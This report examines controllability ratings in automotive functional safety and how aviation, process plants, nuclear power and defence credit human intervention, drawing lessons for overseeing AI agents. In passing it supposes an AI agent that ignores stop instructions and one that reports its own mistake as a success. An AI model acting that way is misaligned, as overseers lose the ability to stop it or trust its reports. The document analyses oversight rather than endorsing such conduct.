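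A later project, CAST, used simulated vehicles to check DRIVE's assumption that accidents become more likely as controllability falls. According to Monkhouse, the results correlated with ratings engineers had made at their desks beforehand. In 2000, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) reissued the British guidelines, with some modifications, as a technical report, *Road vehicles — Development guidelines for vehicle based software*. ISO 26262 followed in 2011 and kept the controllability rating. The 2018 edition is still current, and Omnex expects the third edition in the second quarter of 2028 (*Automotive Standards Update*, 2026).

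### The definition and the classes

ISO 26262 rates controllability, which is whether the people involved can avert a particular harm by reacting in time. According to FAME's *Controllability* (2025), an entry in an EU-funded glossary that cites the standard's 2018 edition, external measures may help them. The people involved can include passengers and people near the car, so a pedestrian who jumps back onto the pavement counts towards controllability as much as a driver who brakes.

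Khastgir, Birrell and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Increased Reliability by Objectification of Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment*, list the classes with their percentages.

| Class | Description | Drivers or other road users who can usually avoid the harm |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | Controllable in general | No percentage |
| C1 | Simply controllable | 99% or more |
| C2 | Normally controllable | 90% to 99% |
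| C3 | Difficult to control or uncontrollable | Less than 90% |

At most one person in a hundred fails to avoid the harm at C1, at most one in ten at C2, and more than one in ten at C3. The second cut-off is ten times the first, which is the kind of constant step the sum rule needs. However, C3 has no lower limit on how many drivers can avoid the harm, so a fault that 85 per cent of drivers could handle gets the same class as one that nobody could.

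A fault rated C1 can still cause harm. If one occurred in 10,000 cars, each in the situation the engineers had rated, up to 100 drivers might fail to avoid the harm.

### What the rating assumes about the driver

*An Enhanced Vehicle Control Model for Assessing Highly Automated Driving Safety* (Monkhouse, Habli and McDermid, 2020) traces safety engineers' main assumptions about drivers to the Vienna Convention, an international treaty on road traffic. The treaty requires every moving vehicle to have a driver, and every driver to be able to control the vehicle at all times. Safety engineers took this legal duty as a description of what drivers do. They assume that the driver is in the control loop, continually watching how the car responds and adjusting the steering, brakes and accelerator. They therefore also assume that the driver is aware of the surrounding traffic and will notice when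 the car misbehaves.

The standard also specifies that the driver is fit to drive, so an engineer rating a steering fault leaves out drunk and exhausted drivers. Because many real drivers are drunk or tired, the percentages describe a somewhat more capable population than the one on the road.

Monkhouse identifies a further assumption in how car systems traditionally handle faults. A system that detects its own failure usually switches itself off and leaves a car that the driver can still drive. Air suspension is a typical example. A car at the wrong ride height for its speed may handle badly, so the system responds to a fault by shutting down and either warning the driver or limiting the car's speed. Limiting the speed keeps the car within the range where an ordinary driver is known to cope.

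Electronic engine control works in a similar way. A monitor compares the torque the driver has asked for with an estimate of what the engine is delivering. Monkhouse gives the example of a rule that acceleration must not exceed the driver's demand by more than 1.5 metres per second squared for longer than one second. The driver can counter a smaller or shorter excess by braking or lifting off the accelerator, but beyond the limit the monitor restricts the engine or shuts it down.

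All this is reasonable when a person is steering the car, but Monkhouse and colleagues warn that automation can make drivers less aware of the road and slower to re-engage.

### The in-wheel motor

The British company Protean Electric makes electric motors that fit inside a car's wheels. If one motor fails, it can push or drag one side of the car and make the car turn (yaw) without any command from the driver. The company's engineers had to decide how many drivers could handle such a fault, which few had ever experienced. *Agonising over ASILs*, by Ellims and Monkhouse, describes this work.

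They treated severity and exposure as fixed for a given situation, because the speed and geometry of a crash largely determine the injuries and a drive motor is in use whenever the car is moving. Controllability was therefore the only rating the design could influence.

In research on emergencies, brake reaction times ranged from 0.32 seconds to more than 4 seconds, and many drivers did not brake at all. But responses within the first half second are largely automatic, and Ellims and Monkhouse argue that the outcome will probably be good if the driver has already learnt a suitable automatic response. A sideways pull from a wheel motor feels much like a gust of wind, which drivers correct by steering before they think about it. In earlier experiments with steering faults, drivers responded within about 0.2 seconds, and the yaw they could tolerate did not seem to depend on its cause. A study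 of wind gusts suggested a yaw limit close to 2.5 degrees per second at 150 km/h.

The engineers then triggered faults in a 2,300 kg test car. Over 89 runs, drivers reacted in under half a second, which is consistent with a reflex, and their reaction times did not differ significantly with the size of the fault. At a torque of 600 newton-metres, the car's yaw reached the limit from the steering experiments. These runs are good evidence that the response is automatic, but weaker evidence about what share of the public would cope, because 89 is the number of runs, not the number of people tested.

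The engineers also had to define failure. Ellims and Monkhouse set the limit at the point where the car reaches the edge of its own lane, before it can leave the lane and hit something. They chose this stricter limit partly because the public can lose confidence in a technology that merely feels dangerous. Monkhouse later recounts that the engineers converted the limits on yaw and sideways acceleration into a maximum power difference between a pair of motors of 30 kilowatts per tonne of car, or 69 kilowatts for a car as heavy as the test vehicle. If the difference exceeds this maximum, a safety mechanism adjusts the motors or shuts them down.

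The engineers therefore worked out what drivers could correct and limited the fault to that, rather than only rating the fault as they found it. The limiter in Werling and colleagues' lane-keeping assistant caps the steering force in much the same way. Ellims and Monkhouse conclude that the industry focuses too much on the ASIL and too little on the limit. If the limit allows twice the yaw that a driver can correct, even a perfectly built monitor will let through faults that the driver cannot handle. This is their most important point, and it applies to any system whose safety relies on a person's response.

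They suggest checking whether a limit suits the people who must respond by asking whether the driver will notice the fault and through which sense, whether a normal driving action corrects it, and whether that action requires thought. Drivers can steer or brake by reflex, but shifting into neutral while moving takes thought, and there may not be time for it. A reflex may also be wrong. For example, when the front wheels lose grip on ice, an inexperienced driver may turn the steering wheel further, which makes things worse.

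Ellims and Monkhouse also object that the standard has no concept of partial control. Many drivers brake too late to avoid a crash but early enough to make it less severe. The controllability classes count this as a failure, so an engineer can account for the benefit only by lowering the severity rating. The standard does not explain how to do this without counting the driver's action twice.

### How many drivers a test needs

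The direct way to measure controllability is to expose ordinary drivers to the fault and count how many cope. *Influence of Expertise on the Judgment of Controllability* (Galaske, Farid and Bengler) describes the form of this test in the RESPONSE 3 Code of Practice, a 2009 industry code. Twenty people who have no special training encounter the fault, and engineers use objective measurements to decide whether each one passes. The function qualifies as C2 only if all twenty pass.

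The number of subjects follows from a short calculation. Suppose a share *p* of all drivers can control the fault, and the test subjects are a random sample. The chance that all *n* of them succeed is *p* multiplied by itself *n* times, or *pⁿ*. To claim with confidence *γ* that at least a share *p* of drivers can cope, the engineers need a test that a function at or below *p* would rarely pass by luck:

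*pⁿ* ≤ 1 − *γ*

Taking logarithms gives *n* log *p* ≤ log(1 − *γ*). Since *p* is less than 1, its logarithm is negative, and dividing by it reverses the inequality. The smallest sufficient test is therefore

*n* = log(1 − *γ*) / log *p*

rounded up to a whole number. At 95 per cent confidence, showing that 90 per cent of drivers can cope takes log 0.05 / log 0.9 = 28.4, or 29 subjects. Showing 99 per cent takes 299. In both cases a single failure sinks the claim.

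If all twenty of the code's subjects control the fault, the formula gives a lower bound of the twentieth root of 0.05, or 0.86. The result therefore supports a claim that about 85 per cent of drivers could control the fault, which is the figure the code uses. C2 starts at 90 per cent, so a fault that only 88 per cent of drivers could control belongs in C3. It would still pass the twenty-person test about 8 per cent of the time.

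The opposite error is much more common. The table shows how often a function would get through each test without a failure.

| Drivers who can really cope | 20 subjects | 29 subjects | 299 subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 4% | 1% | Almost never |
| 90% | 12% | 5% | Almost never |
| 95% | 36% | 23% | Almost never |
| 99% | 82% | 75% | 5% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 97% | 74% |

A function that 95 per cent of drivers can control is well within C2, yet it would fail the 29-person test more than three times in four. A function that just meets the standard for C1 would pass the C2 tests 82 or 75 per cent of the time, depending on the test, but would pass the 299-person test for C1 only once in twenty attempts. To have a good chance of proving C1, a manufacturer needs a function that almost every driver can control. Even a function that 99.9 per cent of drivers can control would fail the C1 test about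 one time in four.

Engineers can make the test easier to pass by allowing one failure, provided they decide this in advance and recruit more people. With one failure allowed, 46 subjects are enough to show that 90 per cent of drivers can control a function, and a function that 99 per cent can control would pass about 92 per cent of the time. For C1, allowing one failure raises the number of subjects needed from 299 to 473.

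These figures cover one fault in one situation. Subjects who have already met the fault may expect it the next time, so each situation needs new subjects. A manufacturer that tested each of NHTSA's 48 driving situations with 299 drivers would need more than 14,000 people, and might have to start again after a redesign. Galaske and colleagues conclude that tests with ordinary drivers can realistically prove controllability only at the 90 per cent level. For C1, engineers therefore usually rely on expert judgement, which is uncomfortable because this class reduces the required assurance most and has the least direct evidence.

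### How far experts agree

Monkhouse defends the use of judgement for conventional cars. The industry has developed its products gradually over decades, and the controls have barely changed in a century, so an experienced engineer has seen many similar faults and many drivers dealing with them. The defence is reasonable, but by the same reasoning, judgement should carry less weight for a product with no such history.

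Galaske and colleagues tested whether expertise makes judgements more consistent. In a BMW simulator, 19 employees who had worked on controllability assessments and 33 people with little or no experience of driver assistance drove through the same faults. In one, the steering assistance pulled steadily to the right on a straight road. In another, a highly automated car prompted the driver, who was busy with a task on the car's screen, to take over because of an obstacle ahead. Each participant rated four situations, each presented twice, on a scale of how disturbing they were.

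The spread of the experts' ratings differed significantly from the lay drivers' in only one of the eight situations. The experts tended to give more critical ratings in all eight, but the difference was statistically significant in only three. Repeating a situation affected both groups about equally. The study had no correct answers for comparison, and participants rated disturbance instead of assigning a C class, so it cannot show whose ratings were more accurate. But it undermines the argument that a few experts can replace a larger panel of drivers because experts agree more closely.

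Raters can disagree widely when the system is unfamiliar. Khastgir and colleagues divided twelve people with functional safety experience into three groups and asked them to rate two hazards of a driverless passenger pod with a top speed of 25 km/h. In the first round, the groups' ratings for the pod hitting a pedestrian or cyclist ranged from ASIL A to ASIL C. After the researchers reshuffled the groups, two chose ASIL C and the third chose QM, three levels lower. Differences in the controllability, severity and exposure ratings all contributed to the disagreement.

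The researchers then supplied rules for converting measurements such as speed and time to collision into severity and controllability classes. All three groups eventually agreed on ASIL A for the other hazard, unintended braking, but their controllability ratings varied more than before for both hazards. Each group had filled gaps in the rules with its own assumptions. Some rules also gave odd results. With hard braking available, an obstacle less than 6 metres away and less than a second to collision, a pod travelling at 11 to 16 km/h was rated C1, but a slower one was rated C2, which means harder to control.

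The safety engineers in Wu and colleagues' study agreed on about 90 per cent of annotations, but they had first calibrated their judgements and were rating a single type of malfunction in conventional cars. Khastgir's participants rated a driverless pod on a scale designed for vehicles with drivers, so they probably disagreed more than they would have about an ordinary car. Most AI deployments are more like the pod than the conventional cars.

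### What controllability does not mean

Controllability means something different in mathematical control theory where, as Monkhouse notes, a system is controllable if some permitted sequence of inputs can move it from one state to another. A car skidding on ice may be controllable in this sense because a perfect sequence of steering and braking would save it. If fewer than 90 per cent of drivers could manage that sequence, the skid is still C3.

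Reliability is how rarely a system fails, while controllability is about what people can do after it fails. A car radio that cuts out every day is unreliable but rated C0. Brakes that fail completely once in a billion hours are reliable, but their failure at motorway speed is rated C3. A developer who cites a low error rate to justify a better controllability class makes the same mistake as one who cites it to lower the exposure class.

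Usability is how easily people can operate a system in normal use. A cruise control with one large button may be very usable, but its controllability depends on whether drivers notice unwanted acceleration and brake in time. Clear warnings can improve both usability and controllability. But a system can become more usable and less controllable if it runs so smoothly that its user gets no practice in correcting it.

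A person's presence makes a hazard controllable only if that person has enough time, a means of averting that particular harm, and the knowledge to use it. The pod in Khastgir and colleagues' workshop had an emergency stop button but no steering wheel or pedals. A passenger who noticed a cyclist in time might prevent a collision by pressing the button. If the pod braked without reason in front of a lorry, the same passenger could do nothing, because the button could only stop the pod, which was already braking.

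Writers on AI often use "controllability" to mean that a system obeys human commands, including a command to stop, but obedience helps only if someone gives the command before the harm occurs. If an agent always stops when told to but can delete a company's database in two seconds, the deletion would be rated C3. Another agent might ignore every instruction to stop, while its payments wait a day in a queue that a clerk checks. If at least 99 in 100 clerks would spot a wrong payment and cancel it in time, the wrong payment would be rated C1.

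## Credit for human intervention in aviation, process plants, nuclear power and defence

In a car, a good controllability rating can lower the required integrity level by two steps, sometimes based on a driver's reaction that takes half a second. Designers of machinery, chemical plants, reactors, weapons and aircraft also rely on people to catch failures, but they disagree about how much credit to give for human intervention, and some attach stricter conditions to it.

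### Avoidance in risk graphs

A risk graph is a decision tree that leads from a few questions about a hazard to an integrity level. In ISO 13849, which covers machinery control systems, the questions are how bad the injury would be, how often or how long people are exposed, and whether someone could avoid the harm. The answer to the last question is P1 if avoidance is possible under specific conditions and P2 if it is scarcely possible. The result is a performance level from a (lowest) to e (highest).

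| Injury | Exposure | Avoidance possible (P1) | Avoidance scarcely possible (P2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slight | Seldom or brief | a | b |
| Slight | Frequent or long | b | c |
| Serious or fatal | Seldom or brief | c | d |
| Serious or fatal | Frequent or long | d | e |

A worker can step back from a slow-moving press but not from a blade that swings out in a fraction of a second. If the worker can avoid the danger, the requirement always drops by exactly one level, which raises the permitted rate of dangerous failures by a factor of between three and ten. The engineer considers how fast the danger develops, whether the worker could see it and get away, and whether the people nearby are trained, but does not have to estimate what percentage of them would escape.

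IEC 61508, the general standard from which ISO 26262 derives, has a similar parameter in its example risk graph. The guidance in IEC 61511, the version for process plants, makes the credit harder to claim, and few drivers' reactions would meet its conditions. An engineer should choose the favourable answer only if something alerts the operator that the safety system has failed, if separate equipment can shut the plant down or everyone can escape, and if the operator has more than an hour or definitely has enough time.

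### Answering an alarm in a process plant

Process engineers often calculate the credit directly, using a method called layer-of-protection analysis. They estimate how often something goes wrong and multiply by the probability that each safeguard fails to stop it. Frederickson (2002), in *The Layer of Protection Analysis (LOPA) method*, reproduces a worked example from a draft annex to IEC 61511. A reactor that makes polymers loses its cooling water, the pressure rises, and a column may rupture and release flammable vapour. The team assumes that the cooling fails once in ten years:

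0.1 per year × 0.1 (something ignites the vapour) × 0.1 (the automatic temperature control fails) × 0.1 (the operator fails to answer the alarm) × 0.1 (someone is nearby) × 0.01 (the relief valve fails) = 10⁻⁷ per year

Without the operator, the result would be 10⁻⁶, so the team credits the operator with a factor of ten. It allows this credit because the alarm runs through a different controller from the temperature control and someone is always in the control room.

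The same draft lists typical failure probabilities for people. A trained person who is not under stress fails once in 100 times, an operator answering an alarm fails once in ten, and a person under stress fails 50% to 100% of the time. If the team assumed an alarm would come on a quiet shift and it comes during an emergency, they have overstated the operator's risk reduction by a factor of five to ten.

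Process plants usually credit an operator's response to an alarm with reducing risk by no more than a factor of ten. In Britain, the Health and Safety Executive's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* treats an alarm and its operator as a low-integrity function if they reduce risk by up to that factor. Above it, the combination counts as a safety instrumented system, for which IEC 61511 is the benchmark. The standard allows a person to be part of such a system, so a company can claim a larger reduction if it produces the evidence. According to AIChE's *Benchmarking Industry Practices for the Use of Alarms As Safeguards* (2013), some companies give alarms no credit, while others allow a factor of 100.

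Better alarm equipment does little to justify a larger credit if the operator remains much more likely to fail than the equipment. If the equipment fails once in 1,000 times and the operator once in ten, the two together still fail about once in ten. ISA (2016), the professional society for automation engineers, notes that many designers have good reason to be uncomfortable about claiming a larger credit, even for an alarm with its own sensors, its own panel and a controller certified to SIL 3.

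*Proven Approaches to Ensuring Operators Can Respond to Critical Process Deviations* (Bridges, 2017) gives the most detailed conditions for crediting an operator's response. Bridges, who runs a process-safety consultancy, thinks many companies are too reluctant to rely on operators, who can recognise a false alarm and prevent a needless shutdown. But the operator has to diagnose the problem, correct it and get clear of danger within a time limit, which should usually be no more than half the time the process takes to become dangerous. The limit should also be more than five minutes if the operator can do everything from the control room, or more than ten if the work is out in the plant. Together these rules rule out credit for responding to any hazard that develops in less than ten minutes, or twenty for work in the plant.

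Bridges also gives no credit to an operator whose own mistake started the problem, because the fatigue, distraction or misunderstanding behind the mistake may still be present. An alarm displayed by the plant's ordinary control system generally gets no extra credit if the analysis already counts that system as a safeguard.

Operators need practice even when they have plenty of time to respond. In one of Bridges's examples, they have more than an hour to switch storage tanks after a low-level alarm. The analysis still lists the response only as a possible safeguard until the site writes a troubleshooting guide and each operator practises the response once a year.

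The practice should bring the probability of failure below 0.1, equivalent to the 90 per cent success rate that separates C2 from C3 in a car. By the formula for tests with drivers, 29 consecutive drills without a failure are needed to support that figure with 95 per cent confidence. A plant with ten operators who each drill once a year would need about three years. Bridges lets companies replace the drills with expert judgement after the first year or two. A small crew could not have completed enough drills by then to support the figure.

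### The first thirty minutes in a nuclear plant

Nuclear regulators usually give no credit for operator actions just after a fault. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) explains in *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024) that if a fault could require protective action within about 30 minutes, the safety system should start automatically and need no human help during that time. The International Atomic Energy Agency suggests a minimum of 30 minutes before crediting control room actions and 60 minutes before crediting work out in the plant.

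Suppose instruments alert the operators to a fault at 10:00. Analysis shows they need 12 minutes to diagnose the fault and plan a response, and another 5 to carry it out. They would probably finish by 10:17, but the safety case has to assume they don't start until 10:30 and finish at 10:35. If the action has to be finished before then, the company should automate it or build a larger safety system, such as one with more cooling water. If the diagnosis takes 40 minutes, the assumed start moves to 10:40.

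ONR counts the 30 minutes from when operators receive the indication, while the association of Western European nuclear regulators counts them from the initiating event. If the instruments take five minutes to reveal a fault, operators have 30 minutes to respond under the British rule and 25 under the European one.

The figure is a design rule meant to produce safety systems that can handle a fault without operators. ONR acknowledges that it does not come from an analysis of how long operators need, which would differ for every fault and every plant. The reason for the rule is that people are most likely to make mistakes just after a fault, when they are under stress, face many alarms at once and do not yet understand what has happened. Their mistakes can also do harm, as at Three Mile Island in 1979, where operators cut back the emergency cooling within minutes because a misleading instrument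 reading led them to believe the system was too full. ONR therefore expects a design in which operators can start a safety system early but can't override one that is working correctly.

The rule applies only to the faults a plant is designed to withstand, while estimates of overall risk use realistic response times. ONR would consider crediting a crane driver with a much faster reaction than the rule allows, because the driver is already controlling the load, few things can go wrong, the faults are obvious and the right response is always to stop. A driver who corrects a sideways pull does not need to diagnose it either, whereas a reactor operator may have to work out which of many faults has set off the alarms. Many AI overseers are more like the reactor operator, because they must work out whether an output is wrong before deciding what to do about it.

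### Autonomy as a rating in US defence

For software, MIL-STD-882E, the Department of Defense's *System Safety* standard (2012), replaces probability with the degree of control that the software has, because engineers can't estimate software failure rates as they do for hardware. It defines five control categories and combines each with the severity of the possible mishap to give a software criticality index from 1 (most demanding) to 5.

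| Control category | What the software does | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls hazardous equipment with no planned way to detect a failure and intervene safely | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls such equipment but leaves time for independent safety mechanisms to act, or shows information on which an operator must act immediately | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
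| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that someone or something else must complete, or informs critical decisions, with several independent safeguards | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4. Influential | Informs an operator's decisions, but no operator action is needed to avoid a mishap | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5. No safety impact | Has no control over hazardous equipment and supplies no safety information | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

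The index determines the level of rigour. At index 1, developers must analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and carry out in-depth safety testing. At index 2 they need not analyse the code, and at index 3 they need not analyse the design either. Index 4 requires only safety-specific testing, and index 5 requires no analysis or testing.

Autonomy by itself therefore raises the requirement. For a critical mishap, one step below catastrophic, the index goes from 4 to the stricter 1 as the software moves from influential to autonomous, although the possible harm stays the same. For a catastrophic mishap, categories 1 and 2 both give index 1, so the chance to intervene does not lower the requirement.

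Software that only displays information still ranks high, in category 2, if an operator must act on it immediately to prevent an accident. A human approval step doesn't automatically place software in category 3. If a hospital agent proposes doses and a pharmacist must release each one, the arrangement would still need several independent safeguards against a wrong dose to qualify for category 3.

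An engineer can settle much of this from the system's design, without guessing what share of operators would react in time. This helps with new technology, which has no record of human performance. But nothing in the table measures whether the intervention works. The requirement is also negotiable. If a programme skips the work for index 1, its manager must either fund it or prepare a formal assessment for accepting a high risk.

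The 2012 edition is still in force with one amendment. *MIL-STD-882E*, a Pentagon presentation (DeLuca and Vega, 2024), reports that the Department of Defense issued Change 1 in September 2023 as part of its work on reducing harm to civilians. A technical group had since identified 62 gaps in the standard, but a new edition, 882F, still needed approval. In May 2026 the Department of the Air Force (2026) was still citing 882E with Change 1.

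### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation engineers rate only the severity of a failure's effects, but that rating depends on what they assume the pilots will do. The credit for human intervention is therefore implicit in the severity class. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined one such case in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), after two crashes killed 346 people.

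The 737 MAX had larger engines than its predecessor, and these tended to push the nose up in some conditions. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to counter this. When either of two sensors indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle, MCAS moved the stabiliser, the adjustable surface at the tail, to push the nose down. Pilots could stop the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the sensor reading stayed high, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later.

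Boeing had to rate the severity of an unintended MCAS activation. Following guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), it assumed that pilots would readily recognise the stabiliser movement, counter it without exceptional skill or strength, and take "immediate action" to relieve the force on the controls. It also assumed that, if the movement continued, pilots would follow a memorised procedure that includes switching off the electric stabiliser controls. The NTSB's account does not specify how many seconds "immediate" allows.

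On these assumptions, Boeing classified the hazard as "major", meaning it could make the aircraft harder to control or increase the crew's workload. If Boeing had assumed that some crews would not recover, the worst effect would have been the loss of the aircraft, which is classified as "catastrophic". Certification rules generally allow a major failure about once in 100,000 flight hours and a catastrophic one about once in a billion. They also do not allow any single failure to be catastrophic, and a single faulty sensor could activate MCAS. The assumption about pilots therefore affected both how much evidence Boeing needed and whether the design was acceptable.

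Boeing tested the assumption only partly in a flight simulator. Engineers moved the simulated stabiliser as MCAS would and watched how pilots responded. They did not simulate the sensor fault that would trigger MCAS, so the pilots never saw the fault's other effects. In 2016, after Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds, pilots evaluated the hazard again in the simulator, and the classification stayed the same.

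On 29 October 2018, the left sensor on Lion Air flight 610 read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. The captain's control column began to shake, warning of an approaching stall, and the two sides of the cockpit showed different speeds and altitudes. When the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds. The crew countered it, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. Later in the flight, MCAS activated more than 20 times in six minutes, and the crew did not fully counter the last few inputs.

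A different crew had faced the same fault on the aircraft's previous flight. They also had to counter MCAS several times before the captain noticed the pattern and switched off the electric controls. The captain then switched them back on, saw the problem return and switched them off again for the rest of the flight, and the crew reached its destination.

Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered a change to the flight manual that described the fault and told pilots to leave the electric trim controls switched off. On 10 March 2019, the crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 met a similar fault. They discussed switching off the electric trim, and the flight data are consistent with their having done so. But the aircraft was already so far out of trim that they had to keep pulling on the control column. The data suggest that the electric trim was on again about half a minute before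 the crash, and MCAS then pushed the nose down again.

The three crews each responded differently, and the NTSB found that no response matched Boeing's assumptions. It concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several alerts at once would affect pilots, and recommended that the FAA require manufacturers to account for these effects in all airliners. It also asked the FAA to develop validated methods for testing assumptions about pilots. A joint FAA-industry study had reported the lack of such methods in 2002.

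### Conditions for credit

The same conditions for credit recur across these industries. The person must have enough time, a clear signal and a practised response, and must not depend on anything the original failure has already affected. Having plenty of one does not make up for lacking another. The operators with an hour to switch tanks received no credit until they had practised. The 737 MAX crews had memorised a procedure, but the warnings did not clearly point to it, and the time between MCAS inputs was far too short for a careful diagnosis.

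Independence is the easiest condition to overlook. On the 737 MAX, one bad sensor both activated MCAS and produced misleading warnings, which made it harder for the pilots to recognise the failure they had to correct. A test that simulated only the stabiliser's movement could not reveal this. An overseer who relies solely on an AI agent's own summary of its actions has a similar problem, because whatever caused the agent's mistake may also have led it to report the mistake as a success.

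Even when every condition holds, process engineers usually credit a person's response with at most a tenfold reduction in risk, and they count it only once in each accident sequence. They do not credit a second alarm for the same operator with another tenfold reduction, because an operator who is distracted or has misunderstood the situation may ignore both alarms. Similarly, a company that has one employee approve an AI agent's payments and later audit them should not multiply the risk reductions from the two checks as if they were independent.

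## Controllability in driver assistance and driverless cars

Pilots and reactor operators stay at the controls even when automation does most of the work. Car makers have been reducing the driver's role in stages, first relieving drivers of steering and braking, then of watching the road, and finally removing them from the car. With each stage, the possibility that a driver might react becomes a weaker reason for engineers to lower the required assurance.

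### Who watches and who responds

SAE International, an engineering society, classifies driving automation from Level 0 (none) to Level 5 (the car can drive itself anywhere). Levels 2, 3 and 4 differ in what the driver must do.

| Level | What the system does | Who watches the road | Who responds when the system can't cope | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | The driver, all the time | The driver, at once and perhaps without warning | Tesla Autopilot |
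| 3 | Drives within its operational design domain | The system | The driver, when the system asks | Mercedes-Benz Drive Pilot |
| 4 | Drives within its operational design domain | The system | The system | Waymo's robotaxis |

In testimony to a US House committee, Koopman (2023) separates Levels 2 and 3, where the computer may depend on a human driver, from Levels 4 and 5, where it does not. Level 3 is an awkward compromise in which the driver may read email but must be ready to take over. Hua, Antona-Makoshi and Neurauter (2025) found in *Status and Challenges of Level 3 Automated Driving Systems* that three companies had put Level 3 systems on sale by August 2025: Honda in Japan, BMW in Germany, and Mercedes-Benz in Germany and parts of the United States.

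The level of automation can change the ASIL even when the possible crash stays the same. In NHTSA's *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic Automated Lane Centering System*, Brewer, Becker and colleagues (2018) rated five hazards of a system that steers a car along its lane. They rated Level 2 twice, once with an attentive driver and once with an inattentive one, because a manufacturer can foresee that some drivers will stop paying attention. Four of the hazards, including a sudden loss of lane centring, were ASIL B with an attentive driver but ASIL D with an inattentive one and at Level 3 and above. The fifth hazard, in which the system actively steers the car out of its lane, was ASIL D in every case, even with an attentive driver.

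The ratings behind the change from B to D follow from the table. ASIL D requires S3, E4 and C3. If only controllability depends on the driver's attention, an attentive driver can bring the situation down to ASIL B or lower only if controllability is C1 or better, which means at least 99 in 100 drivers would have to avoid the harm.

### How well drivers supervise

An experiment that bears on this figure comes from André Wiggerich of Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute, in *Development of a Performance-Based Procedure for SAE Level 2 Driver Engagement Assessments*. The 39 participants had never used continuous driver assistance. Each followed another car around a closed track in a Tesla Model 3, 20 using Autopilot with their hands on the wheel and 19 driving manually. After about half an hour, the car in front swerved at 60 km/h, roughly a second before it would have hit a stationary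 target. Autopilot could not avoid the target without the driver's help.

Three of the Autopilot drivers and none of the manual drivers hit the target. With such small groups, that difference was not statistically significant, but the difference in safety margin was. At their closest, the Autopilot drivers were on average 1.3 seconds from a collision, compared with 3.8 seconds for the manual drivers. Part of this gap may come from following distance, since Autopilot was preset to its closest setting while the manual drivers chose their own distance.

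Wiggerich used the twenty-person test from the RESPONSE 3 code, which requires all twenty participants to succeed, and the Autopilot group failed it. If 99 per cent of drivers could cope, three or more collisions in a group of twenty would happen in only about one test in a thousand, compared with about one in three if 90 per cent could cope. The result is therefore hard to reconcile with C1, but it can't distinguish C2 from C3. It also concerns beginners facing an obstacle, a different hazard from a sudden loss of lane centring.

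People supervise badly in part because they have so little to do. Brewer and colleagues cite simulator studies in which drivers took 0.8 to 1.5 seconds longer to brake after less than an hour of automated driving than when driving manually. At 130 km/h, the car travels 29 to 54 metres in that extra time. The drivers who corrected for Protean's faulty wheel motors were already steering, and they needed less than half a second in total.

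Better automation can make drivers less attentive. Brewer and colleagues describe a magazine's tests in which the lane-keeping systems of several luxury cars switched themselves off at least once a mile on average, so drivers had good reason to stay alert. Drivers have much less reason to do so when a system needs help once a month. Manufacturers can use a camera to check where the driver is looking, but Wiggerich points to earlier experiments in which people had severe difficulty avoiding a target even with their hands on the wheel and their eyes on the road. Brewer and colleagues add that any system meant to enforce attention would need its own functional safety assessment.

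### Confusion over who is driving

Drivers may also be wrong about what the car is doing. In *Application of SOTIF for the assessment of HMIs*, van der Ploeg, Subraveti and colleagues (2025) describe mode confusion as a mismatch between a user's mental model of a system and reality. A driver might press the wrong button, believe that automated steering is on, and let go of the wheel.

The on-road studies they review suggest that such confusion is common. Mica Endsley, a human-factors researcher, drove a Tesla Model S for six months and found this confusion to be the most frequent problem. The lever for the automation sat just below the turn signal, so several times the car sped up when she meant to change lanes. In a 2020 study by Wilson and colleagues, participants believed the car was steering itself when only cruise control or no automation at all was on. Often they learned of the mistake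 only because a researcher in the car told them.

None of the confusion in these studies led to a dangerous event. But the drivers were research participants, some with an observer beside them, and an ordinary driver has no one to point out the mistake. Such confusion reduces controllability in a way that reaction times don't measure, because a driver who thinks the car is steering has no reason to react until it leaves its lane.

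### Ten seconds to take over

At Level 3, the driver has a set time to take over instead of having to react immediately. UN Regulation 157, which governs automated lane keeping in countries that apply UN vehicle rules, requires the system to give the driver at least ten seconds. According to Hua and colleagues, the regulation originally limited speed to 60 km/h and prohibited lane changes, but now allows lane changes and speeds of up to 130 km/h. In ten seconds, a car covers 167 metres at the old limit and 361 metres at the new one. The system must either detect the need for a takeover that far ahead or keep driving safely while the driver prepares. It needs a second steering computer to control the car for those ten seconds if the first fails without warning.

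Whether ten seconds is enough depends on what the driver was doing. Hua and colleagues report an average takeover time of about 5.6 seconds in non-urgent situations. Alms and Wagner found seven seconds adequate even for drivers busy with something else, and Heinrich and colleagues found ten adequate for a simple blocked road. Kuehn and colleagues argued that ten may be too few for someone reading or using a tablet. In a simulator study by Merat and colleagues, drivers took 10 to 15 seconds to resume control and up to 40 seconds (more than 1.4 kilometres at 130 km/h) to regain stable control, partly because the automation switched off at unpredictable moments.

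Controllability depends on the slowest drivers, so average takeover time is a poor measure of it. If the average is 5.6 seconds, the share of drivers who need more than ten seconds might be one in 1,000 or one in ten. Hua and colleagues note that drivers with less time respond sooner but less effectively, so a test has to measure both when drivers touch the wheel and whether they avoid the harm.

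Some drivers may not respond at all. Hua and colleagues cite a study by Shi and Frey that found a 3.38 per cent rate of sleeping during Level 3 driving. If that share of drivers were asleep when a takeover request came and did not wake in time, sleep alone would cause more than three times the failures that C1 allows. The BMW traffic-jam system stops the car in its lane if the driver doesn't respond, and Brewer and colleagues assume C3 for Level 3. Neither approach relies on the driver's response, which seems right on this evidence.

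### Ratings that outlast the driver

Driverless cars often use brakes, lights and steering from a model designed for a human driver. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019), in *The Implicit Controllability Pitfall for autonomous system safety*, warn that the ASILs of these parts may already include credit for a driver's reaction. When a company removes the driver, the ratings stay the same even though that credit no longer applies.

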